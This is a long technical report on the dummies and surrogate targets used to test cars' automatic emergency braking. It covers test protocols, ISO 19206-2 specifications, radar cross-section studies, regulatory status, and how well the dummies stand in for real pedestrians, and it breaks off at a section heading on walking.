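# Test dummies and other stand-ins in AI safety testing: how well they represent real people and real hazards

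## How a braking test with a dummy works

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a car's brakes without the driver when sensors and software detect an imminent collision. Manufacturers built the early systems mainly to keep cars from rear-ending other cars. Later versions also respond to pedestrians. Motor vehicles killed 6,272 pedestrians in the United States in 2019, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the federal rule that requires AEB on new light vehicles.

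Testing whether such a system works requires driving a car at a pedestrian. Test laboratories may not do this to a living person, so they use a surrogate, an object that takes the person's place. The usual surrogate is a pedestrian target, commonly called a dummy. It is a soft mannequin that a car can strike and that follows a published specification. If the car stops for the dummy, concluding that it would also stop for a person requires assuming that its perception system responds to the dummy as it would to a person in the same place. The perception system consists of the car's sensors and the software that turns their measurements into a list of objects, each with a class, a position and a speed.

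Much of the published testing comes from five organisations. Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, awards the star ratings that European car buyers see. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is an American research body funded by motor insurers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the US federal agency that writes binding vehicle standards and runs a consumer rating programme. It added pedestrian braking to those ratings in December 2024, then postponed the change by a model year (NHTSA, 2025). AAA, a federation of North American motoring clubs, and ADAC, the largest German motoring club, run their own track tests.

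### One run, from start to score

In the simplest test, an adult dummy walks out from the kerb in daylight with nothing in the way. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) sets the dummy's speed at 5 km/h and the car's at between 10 and 60 km/h. The example here uses a car travelling at 40 km/h.

The test takes place on a dry, nearly level track, with no rain and more than 2,000 lux of light. The laboratory first clears any other object that might disturb a sensor from within five metres of the car's path, and nothing in the background may have an outline like the dummy's. The dummy stands at the roadside on a low platform driven by a belt or a motor. A robot usually controls the car's steering and speed because the tolerances are tight. The car may exceed its set speed by at most 1 km/h and stray at most 5 cm to either side, and the dummy's walking pace must stay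 within 0.2 km/h of its set value.

The car and the dummy then move, timed to collide at a chosen point across the car's width if nothing intervened. Engineers describe the approach by time to collision, the seconds left before impact if car and pedestrian keep their present speed and course. In Euro NCAP's *Test Protocol* (2015), its first for pedestrian braking, the test started at a time to collision of four seconds, when a car at 40 km/h is 44 metres away. The dummy had to be walking at a steady speed by the time it was 3 metres from the car's centreline. A dummy walking at 5 km/h is then 2.2 seconds from the projected impact at the middle of the bonnet, and a car at 40 km/h is 24 metres away.

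In those two seconds, the car's software must work out distance and closing speed from camera images and radar echoes. Some cars add lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The software must detect an object and classify it, because a walking adult calls for a different response from a bollard or a blowing plastic bag. It must also track the object across enough frames to estimate where it is heading. When the predicted paths of the car and the object cross and the time to collision falls below a threshold the manufacturer has chosen, the software applies the brakes.

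The laboratory observes none of this directly. Euro NCAP infers the moment of activation from the car's motion. It finds the first point at which deceleration exceeds 3 m/s², then traces back to where it first passed 1 m/s². FCA, the carmaker, complained to NHTSA that such tests give too much weight to the brakes and too little to the perception system, and suggested that a regulation could instead be based on the system's internal command to brake. The complaint has some merit, because a car with mediocre recognition and excellent brakes can get the same result on the track as a car with the opposite mix.

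A run ends when the car stops, when it touches the dummy, or when the dummy has walked out of its path. A car can therefore avoid contact without stopping if it slows enough for the dummy to get across. If there is contact, the key measurement is the impact speed, which each testing organisation treats differently. Euro NCAP sorts it into colour bands, from green for full credit through yellow, orange and brown to red for none. In the IIHS tests described in *Front crash prevention*, an adult dummy crosses at night and a child dummy by day, with the car travelling at 12 and 25 mph (19 and 40 km/h). IIHS awards points for the average speed reduction over three runs at each speed. NHTSA gives no credit for slowing down, because its standard requires that the car not touch the mannequin. Manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply, though on 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving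 that date to September 2031, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

Braking tests cover only some of the possible combinations of speed and impact point. The current European grid has six car speeds and five impact points for the daylight crossing alone. Before testing starts, the manufacturer predicts a colour for each combination, and the laboratory then checks a random selection, normally five. A European score is therefore based partly on measurements and partly on the manufacturer's spot-checked predictions.

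### What half a second costs

Whether the car stops in time depends on when it starts braking. A car at speed *v* that brakes at a constant deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. Good tyres on dry asphalt allow a deceleration of about 1 g, or 9.8 m/s², at best. At that rate, a car travelling at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) stops in 6.3 metres, a distance it would cover in 0.57 seconds at its original speed. Full braking must therefore begin at a time to collision of 0.57 seconds or more. Real brakes also need a moment to build up pressure, so the car must apply them even earlier.

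If the software recognises the pedestrian half a second later, the car travels another 5.6 metres before it brakes, leaving only about 70 centimetres. It hits the pedestrian at 38 km/h, having lost almost no speed. For a car that begins braking a time *δ* after the last moment at which it could still stop in time, the impact speed is √(2*avδ*), provided it brakes before contact. Because of the square root, the impact speed rises fastest in the first few hundredths of a second of delay.

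| Delay past the last moment, at 40 km/h | Extra distance travelled | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.6 m | 12 km/h |
| 0.1 s | 1.1 m | 17 km/h |
| 0.2 s | 2.2 m | 24 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 5.6 m | 38 km/h |

The scores are sensitive in the same way. Euro NCAP gives the example of a 60 km/h run at a stationary motorcycle, scored on the same chart it uses for crossing pedestrians. Green means no contact, and red means an impact above 30 km/h. By the formula above, braking a little over a fifth of a second later can turn a green result red.

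A manufacturer could gain a margin by making the car brake earlier, and all of them do to some extent, but pedestrians can change their minds. A person walking at 5 km/h toward the middle of a car's path is about 80 centimetres from the car's centreline 0.57 seconds before impact. If the car is 1.8 metres wide, they have only just stepped in front of it. Half a second earlier they are still more than half a metre clear of its side, and could easily be about to stop at the kerb. A system that brakes hard at that point will often brake for people who were never going to cross, with other traffic close behind. If a car slows by more than 35 km/h from a speed of 40 km/h or above, Euro NCAP asks the manufacturer for a dossier to show that false alarms are rare in real driving.

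The software has little time to recognise a pedestrian, so a dummy that is slightly easier or harder to recognise than a person affects the test result. Suppose a system needs two more camera frames to recognise a person in a winter coat than to recognise the dummy. At 20 frames a second, that is a delay of a tenth of a second, which is enough for a car that stopped in time on the track to hit the person at 17 km/h on the road.

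### What a dummy has to be

Euro NCAP's 2015 protocol required a dummy that looked like a typical pedestrian to a camera, radar at two frequencies, lidar and a PMD sensor (a camera that measures distance by timing reflected light). A car had to be able to hit it at up to 60 km/h without significant damage to the car or the dummy, and the results had to be repeatable.

These demands conflict. An adult body weighs about 75 kilograms, consists mostly of water, and wrecks the front of a car that hits it at 60 km/h. A dummy that laboratories can hit repeatedly has to be light and soft, so its makers must imitate the outline and radar echo of a body with materials that have very little of its mass. The platform has to carry the dummy at an exact speed while adding almost nothing to what the sensors receive, because a real pedestrian has no metal platform underneath.

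Each additional sensor makes a dummy harder to design, because a surface that looks right to a camera may be wrong for radar. The 2015 protocol covered four sensor types and included a request that manufacturers using any other type get in touch. This is sensible, but it reflects the fact that a dummy is designed to be realistic only to the sensors its designers had in mind.

Repeatability conflicts with realism. Two laboratories that test the same car should get the same result, so they need the same dummy with the same posture and gait. Real people vary in all of these, but the dummy represents only one pedestrian. Aptiv, a supplier of driver assistance systems, pointed out that even a person standing still beside a road moves slightly, and suggested that the stationary mannequin should too. NHTSA declined because it lacked an agreed standard and test experience. The agency had a legal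 reason to be cautious, because US law requires vehicle safety standards to be stated in objective terms, and a manufacturer that fails a test is entitled to know exactly which requirement it failed to meet.

Under Euro NCAP's current protocol, laboratories stage small changes in the target's speed, starting point or heading. Euro NCAP does not run verification tests for changes in the target's appearance, rain, fog or low sun, and instead asks the manufacturer for data from real driving. The track tests therefore largely omit the variations that most directly affect whether a car recognises the target.

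### Three meanings of fidelity

People who ask whether a dummy is realistic may be asking any of three things, and the word "fidelity" covers them all.

Signal fidelity is how closely the signal a dummy returns to a sensor matches a person's. An engineer can check it with a radar and a turntable, without a car. Recognition equivalence means that a perception system classifies and tracks the dummy as it would a person in the same place. It depends on the particular software as well as the dummy, so an engineer cannot establish it by measuring the dummy alone. Predictive validity is how well test results forecast outcomes outside the test, such as how often cars of a given model hit people.

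A dummy's signal fidelity does not determine whether a car will recognise it as a pedestrian. A camera system might label a life-size cardboard photograph a pedestrian, even though its signal fidelity for radar is very poor. A dummy can also fall within every published limit for colour and radar echo and still lack a cue that a classifier has learned to rely on. For instance, the mannequins in the US rule move their legs but hold their arms in a fixed pose. This may matter to one car and not to another, so it has to be tested.

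A test can lack predictive validity even when cars recognise the dummy exactly as they would a person. According to NHTSA, 77 percent of pedestrian deaths occur in the dark, so buyers could learn little about who gets killed from a programme that ran only in daylight, even if its dummies were flawless. A test can also have predictive validity without recognition equivalence. If the dummy is harder to recognise than a person by the same margin for every car, the cars will rank the same on the road, but the speeds at which they stop will differ.

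Euro NCAP's *AEB Pedestrian*, an explanation for the general public, mentions the target's articulated limbs and then says that cars which do well can be expected to have a significantly lower risk of pedestrian accidents. That claim is about predictive validity and may well be true, but evidence for it would come from crash records, not from the moving legs, which are a matter of signal fidelity.

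There is a similar leap in the US rule's reasoning about dummy cars. NHTSA rejected real vehicles as targets because of cost and the danger to test staff, and called the soft car it chose instead representative of a genuine vehicle. It cites favourable sensor scans by manufacturers and suppliers in a footnote, but those scans come from a 2015 notice and concern a different surrogate, the SSV. Scans are also primarily evidence about the signals a sensor receives from the dummy. They are evidence about whether the software recognises it as a car only if someone also checked how the software interpreted those signals.

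The older and better-known crash-test dummy has to match the human body's mass, stiffness and mechanical response, such as how a knee bends or a skull decelerates against a bonnet. The same is true of the separate head and leg forms that laboratories fire at a stationary car. No sensor has to recognise these devices, so their colour doesn't affect the result. Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Vulnerable Road User Impact* (2026) allots 20 points to tests of this type, ten for the head and ten for the pelvis and legs. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice Crashworthiness Pedestrian Protection* (2024) takes the same approach in the United States and adopts four devices from the European procedure, including adult and child headforms.

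Engineers calibrate a crash-test dummy against the human body, which will be much the same in twenty years. A pedestrian target, however, has to match a person as the car's software represents one, and that software changes with each new model and sometimes with an overnight update. Evidence that one car's perception system treated a pedestrian target as a person in 2018 does not show that the system in the car that replaced it will do the same.

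## How test targets are specified and approved

Because car software varies and changes, a written specification has to describe the dummy by quantities a laboratory can measure with its own instruments, such as height, colour and radar echo. The main specification in use is the standard ISO 19206-2, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2018 (ISO, 2018). It covers the dummy and the platform that moves it. Other documents set the speeds and timing of a test and the result a car must achieve.

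The standard had European forerunners. The AEB Group, led by the British research centre Thatcham, wrote a procedure for pedestrian braking tests, and the carmakers' association ACEA wrote a specification for a pedestrian target with moving limbs. *Specifications Bicyclist and Bike Target* (2016), from CATS, a European project that designed a cyclist dummy, cites version 1.0 of ACEA's specification. The dummy maker Humanetics (2025) still lists version 2.0 among the specifications its pedestrian target meets. Carmakers therefore helped to define the target used to test their own cars. They know best which properties their sensors respond to, but they had little reason to specify any others.

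The American counterpart, SAE International's *Active Safety Pedestrian Test Mannequin Recommendation* (2023), also describes one adult and one child. It covers only systems that use cameras, lidar or 76 to 78 GHz radar.

### A person in measurable terms

ISO's adult pedestrian target represents a man of median size walking, and its child target represents a six- or seven-year-old running. The standard does not define male or female attributes, on the grounds that a braking system should not depend on a pedestrian's sex. That requirement is sensible, but a test with only one adult figure cannot identify a system that fails to meet it.

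The datasheet *4activePA* (2024), from the Austrian company 4activeSystems, describes an adult dummy that is 1.80 metres tall and 50 centimetres across the shoulders and weighs less than 7 kilograms. The company's *4activePS* (2024) describes a child dummy from its motionless range that is 1.15 metres tall and 30 centimetres across the shoulders and weighs less than 2 kilograms.

A dummy may be static or articulated (with moving legs). The standard specifies that a static adult dummy is posed in the middle of a walking step, with its weight between its feet, and a static child dummy is posed partway through a running step. An articulated dummy's legs must move like a real pedestrian's, but its arms may stay still because real pedestrians do not always swing theirs.

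The standard uses the terms radar cross section and micro-Doppler. Radar cross section is the effective area with which an object reflects radar, usually given in decibels relative to one square metre. Micro-Doppler is the spread of radar frequency shifts that moving parts such as swinging legs produce. ISO uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

| Property | What ISO 19206-2:2018 specifies | Status |
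|---|---|---|
| Posture | Adult about 85° from horizontal, child about 78° | Required |
| Skin | Skin-coloured and non-reflective | Required |
| Clothes | Long-sleeved T-shirt and trousers in different, non-reflective colours, ideally a black shirt and blue jeans | Recommended |
| Fit of clothes | Loose, but without fluttering | Required |
| Radar cross section | Comparable to a real pedestrian of the same size, with the platform included | Recommended |
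| Micro-Doppler of the legs | Comparable to a real pedestrian | Required |
| Arm movement | Realistic, if the dummy has it | Optional |
| Body heat | Comparable to a real pedestrian, if the dummy has it | Optional |
| Gap between shoes and road | No more than 25 mm | Recommended |
| Damage to a car at 60 km/h | Cosmetic only | Recommended |

The standard's firm numbers mostly concern geometry and durability. For the signals that reach a sensor, the main text uses the word "comparable" and leaves the detail to annexes. A target has to meet the requirements only for the sensing technologies it is intended for, so two dummies can both comply with the standard while only one suits a given car.

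The clearest gap is body heat, which thermal cameras can use to detect people in the dark. The dummies in common use in 2018 had no human heat pattern, so ISO made one optional. 4activeSystems sells a heated dummy as an extra.

The platform's visible parts should be transparent or close to the colour of the road, and should not reflect headlamps. The mounting must reflect as little radar as possible, for example by using absorbing material. The dummy must not appear to float, lean unnaturally for its speed, or move its legs while staying in place. It must also meet all its requirements between −5 and +40 °C. ISO chose the lower limit partly because a dummy that works in colder conditions would be difficult to build at a reasonable price.

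### Where the radar limits come from

In ISO's procedure for radar, the laboratory first measures the radar cross section of real people, or of standard reference objects, at every relevant frequency. It then sets an upper and a lower limit around the results. Finally, it measures the dummy, with the radar approaching from different distances and angles, and checks that the values lie between the limits.

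The standard gives few details about the people measured for its reference values. It describes the values as sample measurements of different demographics, compiled into categories, but its clauses on size and radar don't give the number of subjects, their ages or their builds. An example graph for adults at 76 GHz plots the average and the extremes separately for people in clothes and people wearing almost none. A reader couldn't tell from this whether the limits would also fit an old woman in a heavy coat.

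The ISO standard for pedestrian targets sets vague limits on radar cross-section. Rossman, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pedestrian Test Mannequin Radar Cross-section Repeatability Evaluation*, a study for NHTSA, that the standard shows its example limits only as a graph for a single unnamed radar at 77 GHz, without values or formulas. Laboratories are supposed to work out separate limits for each model of radar. Unlike most parts of the ISO series, the pedestrian part also doesn't state what percentage of the measurements must fall inside the limits.

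Rossman and colleagues traced the limits from the graph and used them to measure how steady a dummy's radar echo is. They stood one new adult dummy and one new child dummy, both from 4activeSystems, still on a platform. A robotic cart carrying two commercial car radars rolled towards each dummy, recording from 40 metres away down to 4. The team did this with the dummy turned four ways, and took the dummy apart and rebuilt it between sessions. In ten sessions the radars were half a metre above the ground, and in another ten the cart made one approach with the radars at each of three heights.

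| Share of radar data inside the example limits, lowest to highest session | Adult, one height | Adult, three heights | Child, one height | Child, three heights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side-on to the radar | 84–100% | 100% | 65–100% | 57–100% |
| Facing the radar | 7–100% | 35–100% | 47–100% | 61–100% |
| Facing away | 24–100% | 67–100% | 67–100% | 58–100% |

The same adult dummy, measured with the same radar, was thus almost entirely outside the limits in one session and entirely inside them in another. The low figures alone do not show that the dummy is unsuitable, because ISO's example curve is for a different radar. The spread between sessions is harder to dismiss, since it would remain wherever the limits were set.

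Some of that spread could have come from the radars, so the team measured two metal reflectors of known strength in every session. The corrections based on these reflectors hardly changed, and the team concluded that the variation came from the dummies. This is probably right, although small shifts in position could also have contributed. A metal reflector returns one strong echo, while a dummy returns many weak ones that can add up or cancel when it moves slightly. Whether the dummy or its position caused the variation matters little in practice, because test staff reassemble and reposition the dummy every time a car knocks it over.

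How much this variation affects a braking test depends on the scenario. The adult dummy varied least when side-on to the car, as an adult crossing the road would be, and most when facing toward or away from it, as a pedestrian walking along the road would be. The child dummy also varied when side-on, which matters because child dummies are mostly used to simulate a child running out across the road. The experiment did not include a braking car, so it does not show whether any perception system would have reacted differently from one session to the next.

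According to its contents list, ISO's standard has an advisory annex that describes two ways to verify a dummy in the field using a car. One uses the car's collision warning, and the other is done at the lowest speed at which the system activates. A warning is evidence that this car detects the dummy. To learn whether the car would detect a person at the same moment, the laboratory would need a matching run with a person.

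A new edition could settle some of these points. ISO confirmed the 2018 text in 2024 and marked it for revision. It registered the revision project on 9 October 2024, but the project was still at that first stage in August 2026. The registration lists no proposed changes, and its scope statement repeats the 2018 wording.

### From product to approved target

Under the ISO standard, manufacturers certify their own dummies. The certificate must state which test information the manufacturer used to verify the dummy and which sensor technologies the dummy conforms to. Euro NCAP separately lists the products that its laboratories may use in official tests.

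The Soft Pedestrian 360 Child was recently added to that list. DRI developed the dummy, and its sister company AB Dynamics, a British supplier of test equipment, sells it. Larkin (2026), in *Euro NCAP approves full suite of AB Dynamics ADAS targets*, reported the approval in June 2026. DRI tuned how strongly the dummy reflects radar and laser light, using track measurements from equipment it had built itself. It enclosed the leg motors in foam so that a car has no hard points to hit, and kept each separate part light. With this approval, Euro NCAP's laboratories may use every target AB Dynamics sells, including its cyclists, motorcycles and cars.

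DRI also makes the robotic cart that Rossman and colleagues used to measure 4activeSystems' dummies, and AB Dynamics made the platform those dummies stood on. The field is small enough that one group supplies targets, platforms and the instruments for checking targets. There is no sign that this has distorted a result, but it means few laboratories can check a dummy with fully independent equipment.

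Even an approved dummy may arrive at a laboratory worn, badly repaired or wrongly assembled. Euro NCAP's specification for its soft dummy car calls for the laboratory to verify the target at the start of every test series. ISO's pedestrian standard requires a check after each repair. It also applies its radar recommendation to the dummy and platform together, which matters because laboratories mix brands. Humanetics advertises its dummy as compatible with all common platforms, and a shared mounting plate makes that mechanically true, but a dummy that met the radar limits on one platform could still return a different signal on another.

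Datasheets show that approved dummies differ. Humanetics, whose product is labelled "Euro NCAP certified", offers an adult dummy with fixed walking speeds of 3, 5 and 8 km/h. AB Dynamics' child dummy automatically matches its leg speed to the platform's speed. It has a walking gait, whereas ISO specifies a running child. 4activeSystems offers optional moving arms or a moving head, synchronized with the legs.

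This matters only if cars react differently to the approved makes, and there appears to be no published experiment in which the same car drove at two of them under the same conditions. Rossman and colleagues tested a single make. A comparison would need high accuracy, because a tenth of a second's difference in recognition can decide whether a car stops in time. It would also need many sessions with each make, because a single dummy's radar echo can change so much between sessions that ordinary variation could be mistaken for a difference between makes.

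Carmakers have an interest in whether all approved dummies are equally easy to recognise, because if they are not, a car's rating depends partly on which one the laboratory owns. Approval makes large differences unlikely, since a dummy far from the specification should not be approved. But a car could still recognise one approved dummy a few camera frames later than another, and a difference of that size is enough to change scores.

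### What US law prescribes

An odd result loses a carmaker some points in a consumer rating, but under Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, the US braking rule, it can mean a car fails to comply with the law. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires a system that works for pedestrians at speeds between 10 and 73 km/h. Night tests take place at 0.2 lux or less, once with low beams and once with high beams. Wind may not exceed 6.7 metres per second in pedestrian tests, or 10 in tests with a dummy car.

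The rule defines an adult and a child mannequin by reference to a separate set of regulations, Part 596, and does not prescribe a brand. Part 596, as reprinted on the website CustomsMobile, describes each mannequin as a device that simulates a pedestrian in appearance and radar cross section. For the details, it draws on ISO's pedestrian standard, ISO 19206-2, and on ISO's standards for cyclist dummies and for comparing paint colours by eye. Presumably the pedestrian standard alone did not specify the surfaces precisely enough for a legal test.

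Part 596 also says the description is meant to produce devices precise enough to give repeatable results under similar conditions. The findings of Rossman and colleagues, which NHTSA published a year and a half after the rule, are directly relevant to that aim. A manufacturer whose car touched the mannequin could reasonably question what the mannequin's radar echo had been that day. Whether the objection succeeded would depend on how much the car relied on radar and whether the mannequin was side-on or facing the car.

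The law cites the 2018 edition by date, and NHTSA must publish a notice before it can enforce any other edition. If ISO completes its revision, laboratories in Europe could use a newer dummy while American compliance tests still require the old one.

The rule has been issued, but as of early December 2026 nobody has to comply with it yet. NHTSA amended it in November 2024 after petitions from industry, and kept the 2029 deadline, with an extra year for small manufacturers. A court challenge followed. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an analysis by the American law firm Nelson Mullins, reports that the case is on hold and that the government told the court in March 2026 that it was preparing to amend the rule.

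The two-year delay NHTSA proposed in November would also apply to small manufacturers. The agency's stated reason is that model year 2025 cars have trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. It also wants to clarify how far the test speed may deviate, and asks for data on false braking. Its summary mentions no change to the mannequins. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous to road users.

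The poor results of current cars are probably mostly genuine, since darkness and speed are hard for any system. But under a no-contact rule, variation in the dummy reduces whatever margin a car has left. A carmaker that wants to pass every time has to design for the least favorable variation in the dummy.

Consumer programmes elsewhere use much the same dummies. Humanetics and 4activeSystems both say their pedestrian targets meet the requirements of the Chinese and Japanese programmes, C-NCAP and JNCAP, among others. A peculiarity of the shared design would therefore affect ratings on several continents.

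### Cyclists, motorcycles, cars and small children

The standard for pedestrian targets is one part of a growing series. Connected Automated Driving's *Standards List* gives June 2025 as the publication date for the standard on motorcycle and scooter targets, and October 2025 for a method of testing the platforms. Guidelines for dummy animals and a specification for roadside objects are under development.

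The cyclist target shows how a reference object is developed. The CATS project based the target bicycle's dimensions on data for an average Dutch utility bicycle and filled the gaps by measuring one model, a men's Gazelle Paris Pure with a size 57 frame. The project also considered other European bicycles but had to choose one. The later ISO (2020) standard covers an adult and a child rider, and adds the micro-Doppler of turning wheels and pedalling legs.

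The dummy car in the ISO (2021) standard represents small and compact cars and must look realistic from every side. In tests under the US rule, its surface may flutter by no more than 10 millimetres, and its overall shape may distort by no more than 25. Limits in millimetres make sense for a car because its body is rigid, but they would not for a walking person in loose clothes.

The most recently specified dummies are the smallest. A specification from ISO (2025) describes two motionless dummies, an infant of 9 to 12 months and a two-year-old, and covers the ultrasonic sensors that cars use at close range. 4activeSystems listed dummies of a one-year-old and a two-year-old, 66 and 87 centimetres tall, in its April 2024 datasheet, more than a year before the specification came out.

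## What radar, lidar and infrared sensors receive from a dummy

Radar responds mainly to a dummy's shape and electrical properties, lidar to how strongly its surface reflects one infrared wavelength, and a thermal camera to its surface temperature. Researchers have compared dummies with people several times for radar, but hardly at all for lidar or thermal cameras.

*Human RCS measurements and dummy requirements* argues that radar will be important for pedestrian braking because it works in the dark, and that testing it requires a dummy whose reflections are as close as possible to a person's.

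### How strongly a person reflects radar

An object has a radar cross section of one square metre if its echo is as strong as that of an ideal reflector that intercepts the energy falling on one square metre and scatters it equally in all directions. In decibels relative to one square metre (dBsm), 1 m² is 0, 0.1 m² is −10 and 0.01 m² is −20. A difference of 3 decibels is a factor of about two.

The radar range equation gives the power that returns to the sensor:

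*P*ᵣ = *P*ₜ *G*² *λ*² *σ* / ((4π)³ *R*⁴)

Here *P*ₜ is the transmitted power, *G* is the antenna gain (how tightly the antenna focuses the energy), *λ* is the wavelength, *σ* is the radar cross section and *R* is the distance. Distance enters to the fourth power because the signal spreads out on the way to the pedestrian and again on the way back, so doubling the distance leaves a sixteenth of the power. The greatest distance at which a radar can pick an object out of the noise therefore grows with the fourth root of *σ*. A radar can detect a dummy 19 percent farther away than a person if the dummy's echo is 3 decibels too strong, and 78 percent farther away if it is 10 decibels too strong.

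In a crossing test at 40 km/h, the car needs to detect the pedestrian from a few tens of metres away, where a modern radar usually receives plenty of signal. An error of a few decibels in the dummy's echo will therefore often not change when the car first detects it. The error is more likely to matter when the pedestrian is next to something with a stronger echo, such as a parked car, or when the software uses echo strength to classify objects.

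TCS's *Radarsichtbarkeit von Zweirädern* (2018), a track study by the Swiss motoring club, offers some evidence that echo strength affects how cars behave. Testers drove five cars up behind an electric bicycle and a motor scooter in more than 160 runs, with and without a radar reflector on the two-wheeler. On average, the reflector made the adaptive cruise control (which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead) react earlier. But the Audi's response hardly changed, while the Mercedes-Benz consistently kept a greater distance with the reflector. An error in a surrogate's echo could likewise make one car's test result too good and leave another's unchanged.

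### Why one number is not enough

A person's radar cross section depends on the angle from which it is measured. In *Backscattering Behavior of Vulnerable Road Users Based on High-Resolution RCS Measurements*, Abadpour, Marahrens and colleagues turned a person 1.70 metres tall in front of a radar and recorded values from −16.6 to 0 dBsm, so the strongest echo was about 46 times as strong as the weakest.

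The cause is interference. A body reflects from many places at once, such as the chest, hips and knees, and the radar receives the sum of these echoes. Two equal echoes that arrive in step combine to four times the power of either, but they cancel if they arrive half a wavelength apart, which is about 2 millimetres at 77 GHz. Breathing moves the chest by more than 1 millimetre, and a movement of 1 millimetre towards the radar shortens the echo's round trip by 2 millimetres, enough to make two echoes that were in step cancel.

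Part of the radar signal also bounces off the road on its way, which engineers call multipath propagation. For a radar half a metre above the road and a reflecting point 1.2 metres up, the bounced path is about 3 centimetres longer than the direct one at a distance of 40 metres, and the difference grows as the car approaches. This change makes the echo fade and recover about every 5 metres of travel when the car is 40 metres away, and about every 1.3 metres when it is 20 metres away.

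Wan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Research on ADAS Software Target Based on 77Ghz Millimeter Wave Radar*, report that echoes from common test targets drop rapidly at close range, which they attribute to multipath. Between 4 and 40 metres, the radar cross-section of their adult target varied from −7 to 4 dBsm and that of their child target from −9 to 3 dBsm. These ranges overlap so much that a single reading would not be enough to distinguish an adult dummy from a child dummy.

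A good dummy therefore has to match the whole distribution of a person's echoes, including how often they fade. The usual check discards some of this information. Before comparing their measurements with ISO's example limits, Rossman and colleagues smoothed them with a sliding average 5 metres wide. One of their radars delivered a reading about every 72 milliseconds, so on a car travelling at 40 km/h it would take about six readings in that distance. A dummy's smoothed measurements could stay within the limits even if its echo faded for two or three readings in a row more or less often than a person's. Software that needs several good readings before it confirms a pedestrian would then respond differently to the dummy and the person.

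### Dummies measured beside people

*Radar Cross Section Measurements of Pedestrian Dummies and Humans* (2013) reports early laboratory measurements by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. On average, the dummies then available reflected slightly less radar energy than people. A pedestrian's height had a marked effect on the reflection, particularly at 77 GHz, but clothing had almost none unless it was very thick. The comparison was only qualitative, and it predates the ISO standard by almost six years.

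Three later experiments compared dummies with people. In *Using millimeter-wave radar to evaluate the performance of dummy models*, Lv, Yuan and Bai (2024) tested two dummies they had designed, one filled with microwave-absorbing material and the other with polyethylene foam. In *Investigation of the Radar Cross-Section and its Optimization Potential for ADAS Tests*, Magai, Molnar and colleagues (2025) built a dummy and a platform, guided by the carmakers' specification. Abadpour and colleagues made a foam dummy to match the size of one slim volunteer.

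| Experiment | People compared | Distance | Viewing angles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | 1 man | 15 m | Every 45° | Correlation of 0.79 to 0.93 |
| Magai and colleagues | 5 | 5 to 30 m, in 1 m steps | One | Similar up to 15 m, dummy mostly stronger beyond; correlation of 0.52 |
| Abadpour and colleagues | 1, matched for size | 9 m | Every 30° (person), every 10° (dummy) | Each body part within 2 decibels |

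Lv and colleagues concluded that dummies can replace people in road tests. The high correlations they report are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because a correlation measures whether two curves rise and fall together, not whether they are at the same level. A dummy whose echo was ten times a person's at every point would still have a correlation of 1. At three of the eight angles measured, the man's echo was the weakest and the foam dummy's the strongest. At three others, the absorber-filled dummy's echo was the strongest. All three echoes nearly coincided at only the remaining two angles. The team found no statistically significant differences, but with one man and ten repetitions per angle, that does not establish that the echoes were equal.

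The Hungarian experiment by Magai and colleagues came closer to a real test because it used a commercial radar mounted on a Nissan Leaf on an outdoor track. The radar recorded each stationary subject for 30 seconds at every distance. Most of the average readings were between 0 and 2 for people and between 0 and 10 for the dummy, apparently in decibels, since some values are negative. The dummy's reflection must therefore have been several decibels too strong at some distances, mainly beyond 15 metres. A car travelling at 40 km/h is 24 metres away about two seconds before impact, so a dummy with this fault would make the test too easy at the distances where the car has to detect the pedestrian. Magai and colleagues acknowledge that their design needs refinement.

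Abadpour and colleagues found the closest match between a dummy and a person. They used a radar beam that covered a patch only 20 centimetres across to map the reflecting points on each body. The right elbow measured −20 dBsm on the person and −21 dBsm on the dummy. In the side view, the strongest point on the dummy was 2.5 decibels above the strongest on the person. That difference is small, but it occurs in the view a car has of a crossing pedestrian. The volunteer had to stand still for about 20 minutes at each angle, and both the volunteer and the dummy wore thin, dry cotton. The result is good evidence that foam can imitate the radar reflections of a motionless person in light clothes.

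None of these four studies compared people with the dummies in official use. Rossman and colleagues measured commercial dummies but no people, and the three later studies compared people with dummies built by or for the researchers. The ISO standard contains some comparisons of its own, but an independent experiment with an approved dummy, its platform and a varied group of people would be more useful than any of these.

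### Giving foam the reflection of skin

Foam is nearly transparent to radar, so an untreated foam dummy would return echoes mostly from its motors, wires and frame. A human body reflects radar from its surface, because waves at 76–77 GHz barely penetrate the skin. In *RCS Patterns of Pedestrians at 76–77 GHz*, Chen and Chen (2014) studied human reflections to find features that would let a radar detect pedestrians reliably with few false alarms.

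*Artificial Skin for 76-77 GHz Radar Mannequins* describes a covering of several layers of conductive fabric on a conducting backing. Its designers matched the reflectivity of dry human skin by choosing the thickness and conductivity of the layers, and the backing keeps the radar from detecting the mechanism inside. They checked the result against measurements of real people. According to Ohio State University's *Artificial Skin Design for Human Surrogates*, the work was a collaboration with Indiana University and Toyota. The university also says that competing surrogates cannot produce realistic responses, but it is promoting its own technology, and the other comparisons do not support such a broad claim.

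A bicycle is harder to imitate because it is made largely of metal tubes and thin spokes, whose echoes change sharply with angle. *Surrogate Bicycle Design for Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Pre-Collision Testing* describes a surrogate meant to match, from every direction, the radar response of a real bicycle that was popular in the United States in 2014. The paper contrasts this with a European surrogate, the only other one at the time. The new surrogate also had to survive being hit at 30 mph (48 km/h), which ruled out copying the metal frame.

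### What walking adds to the echo

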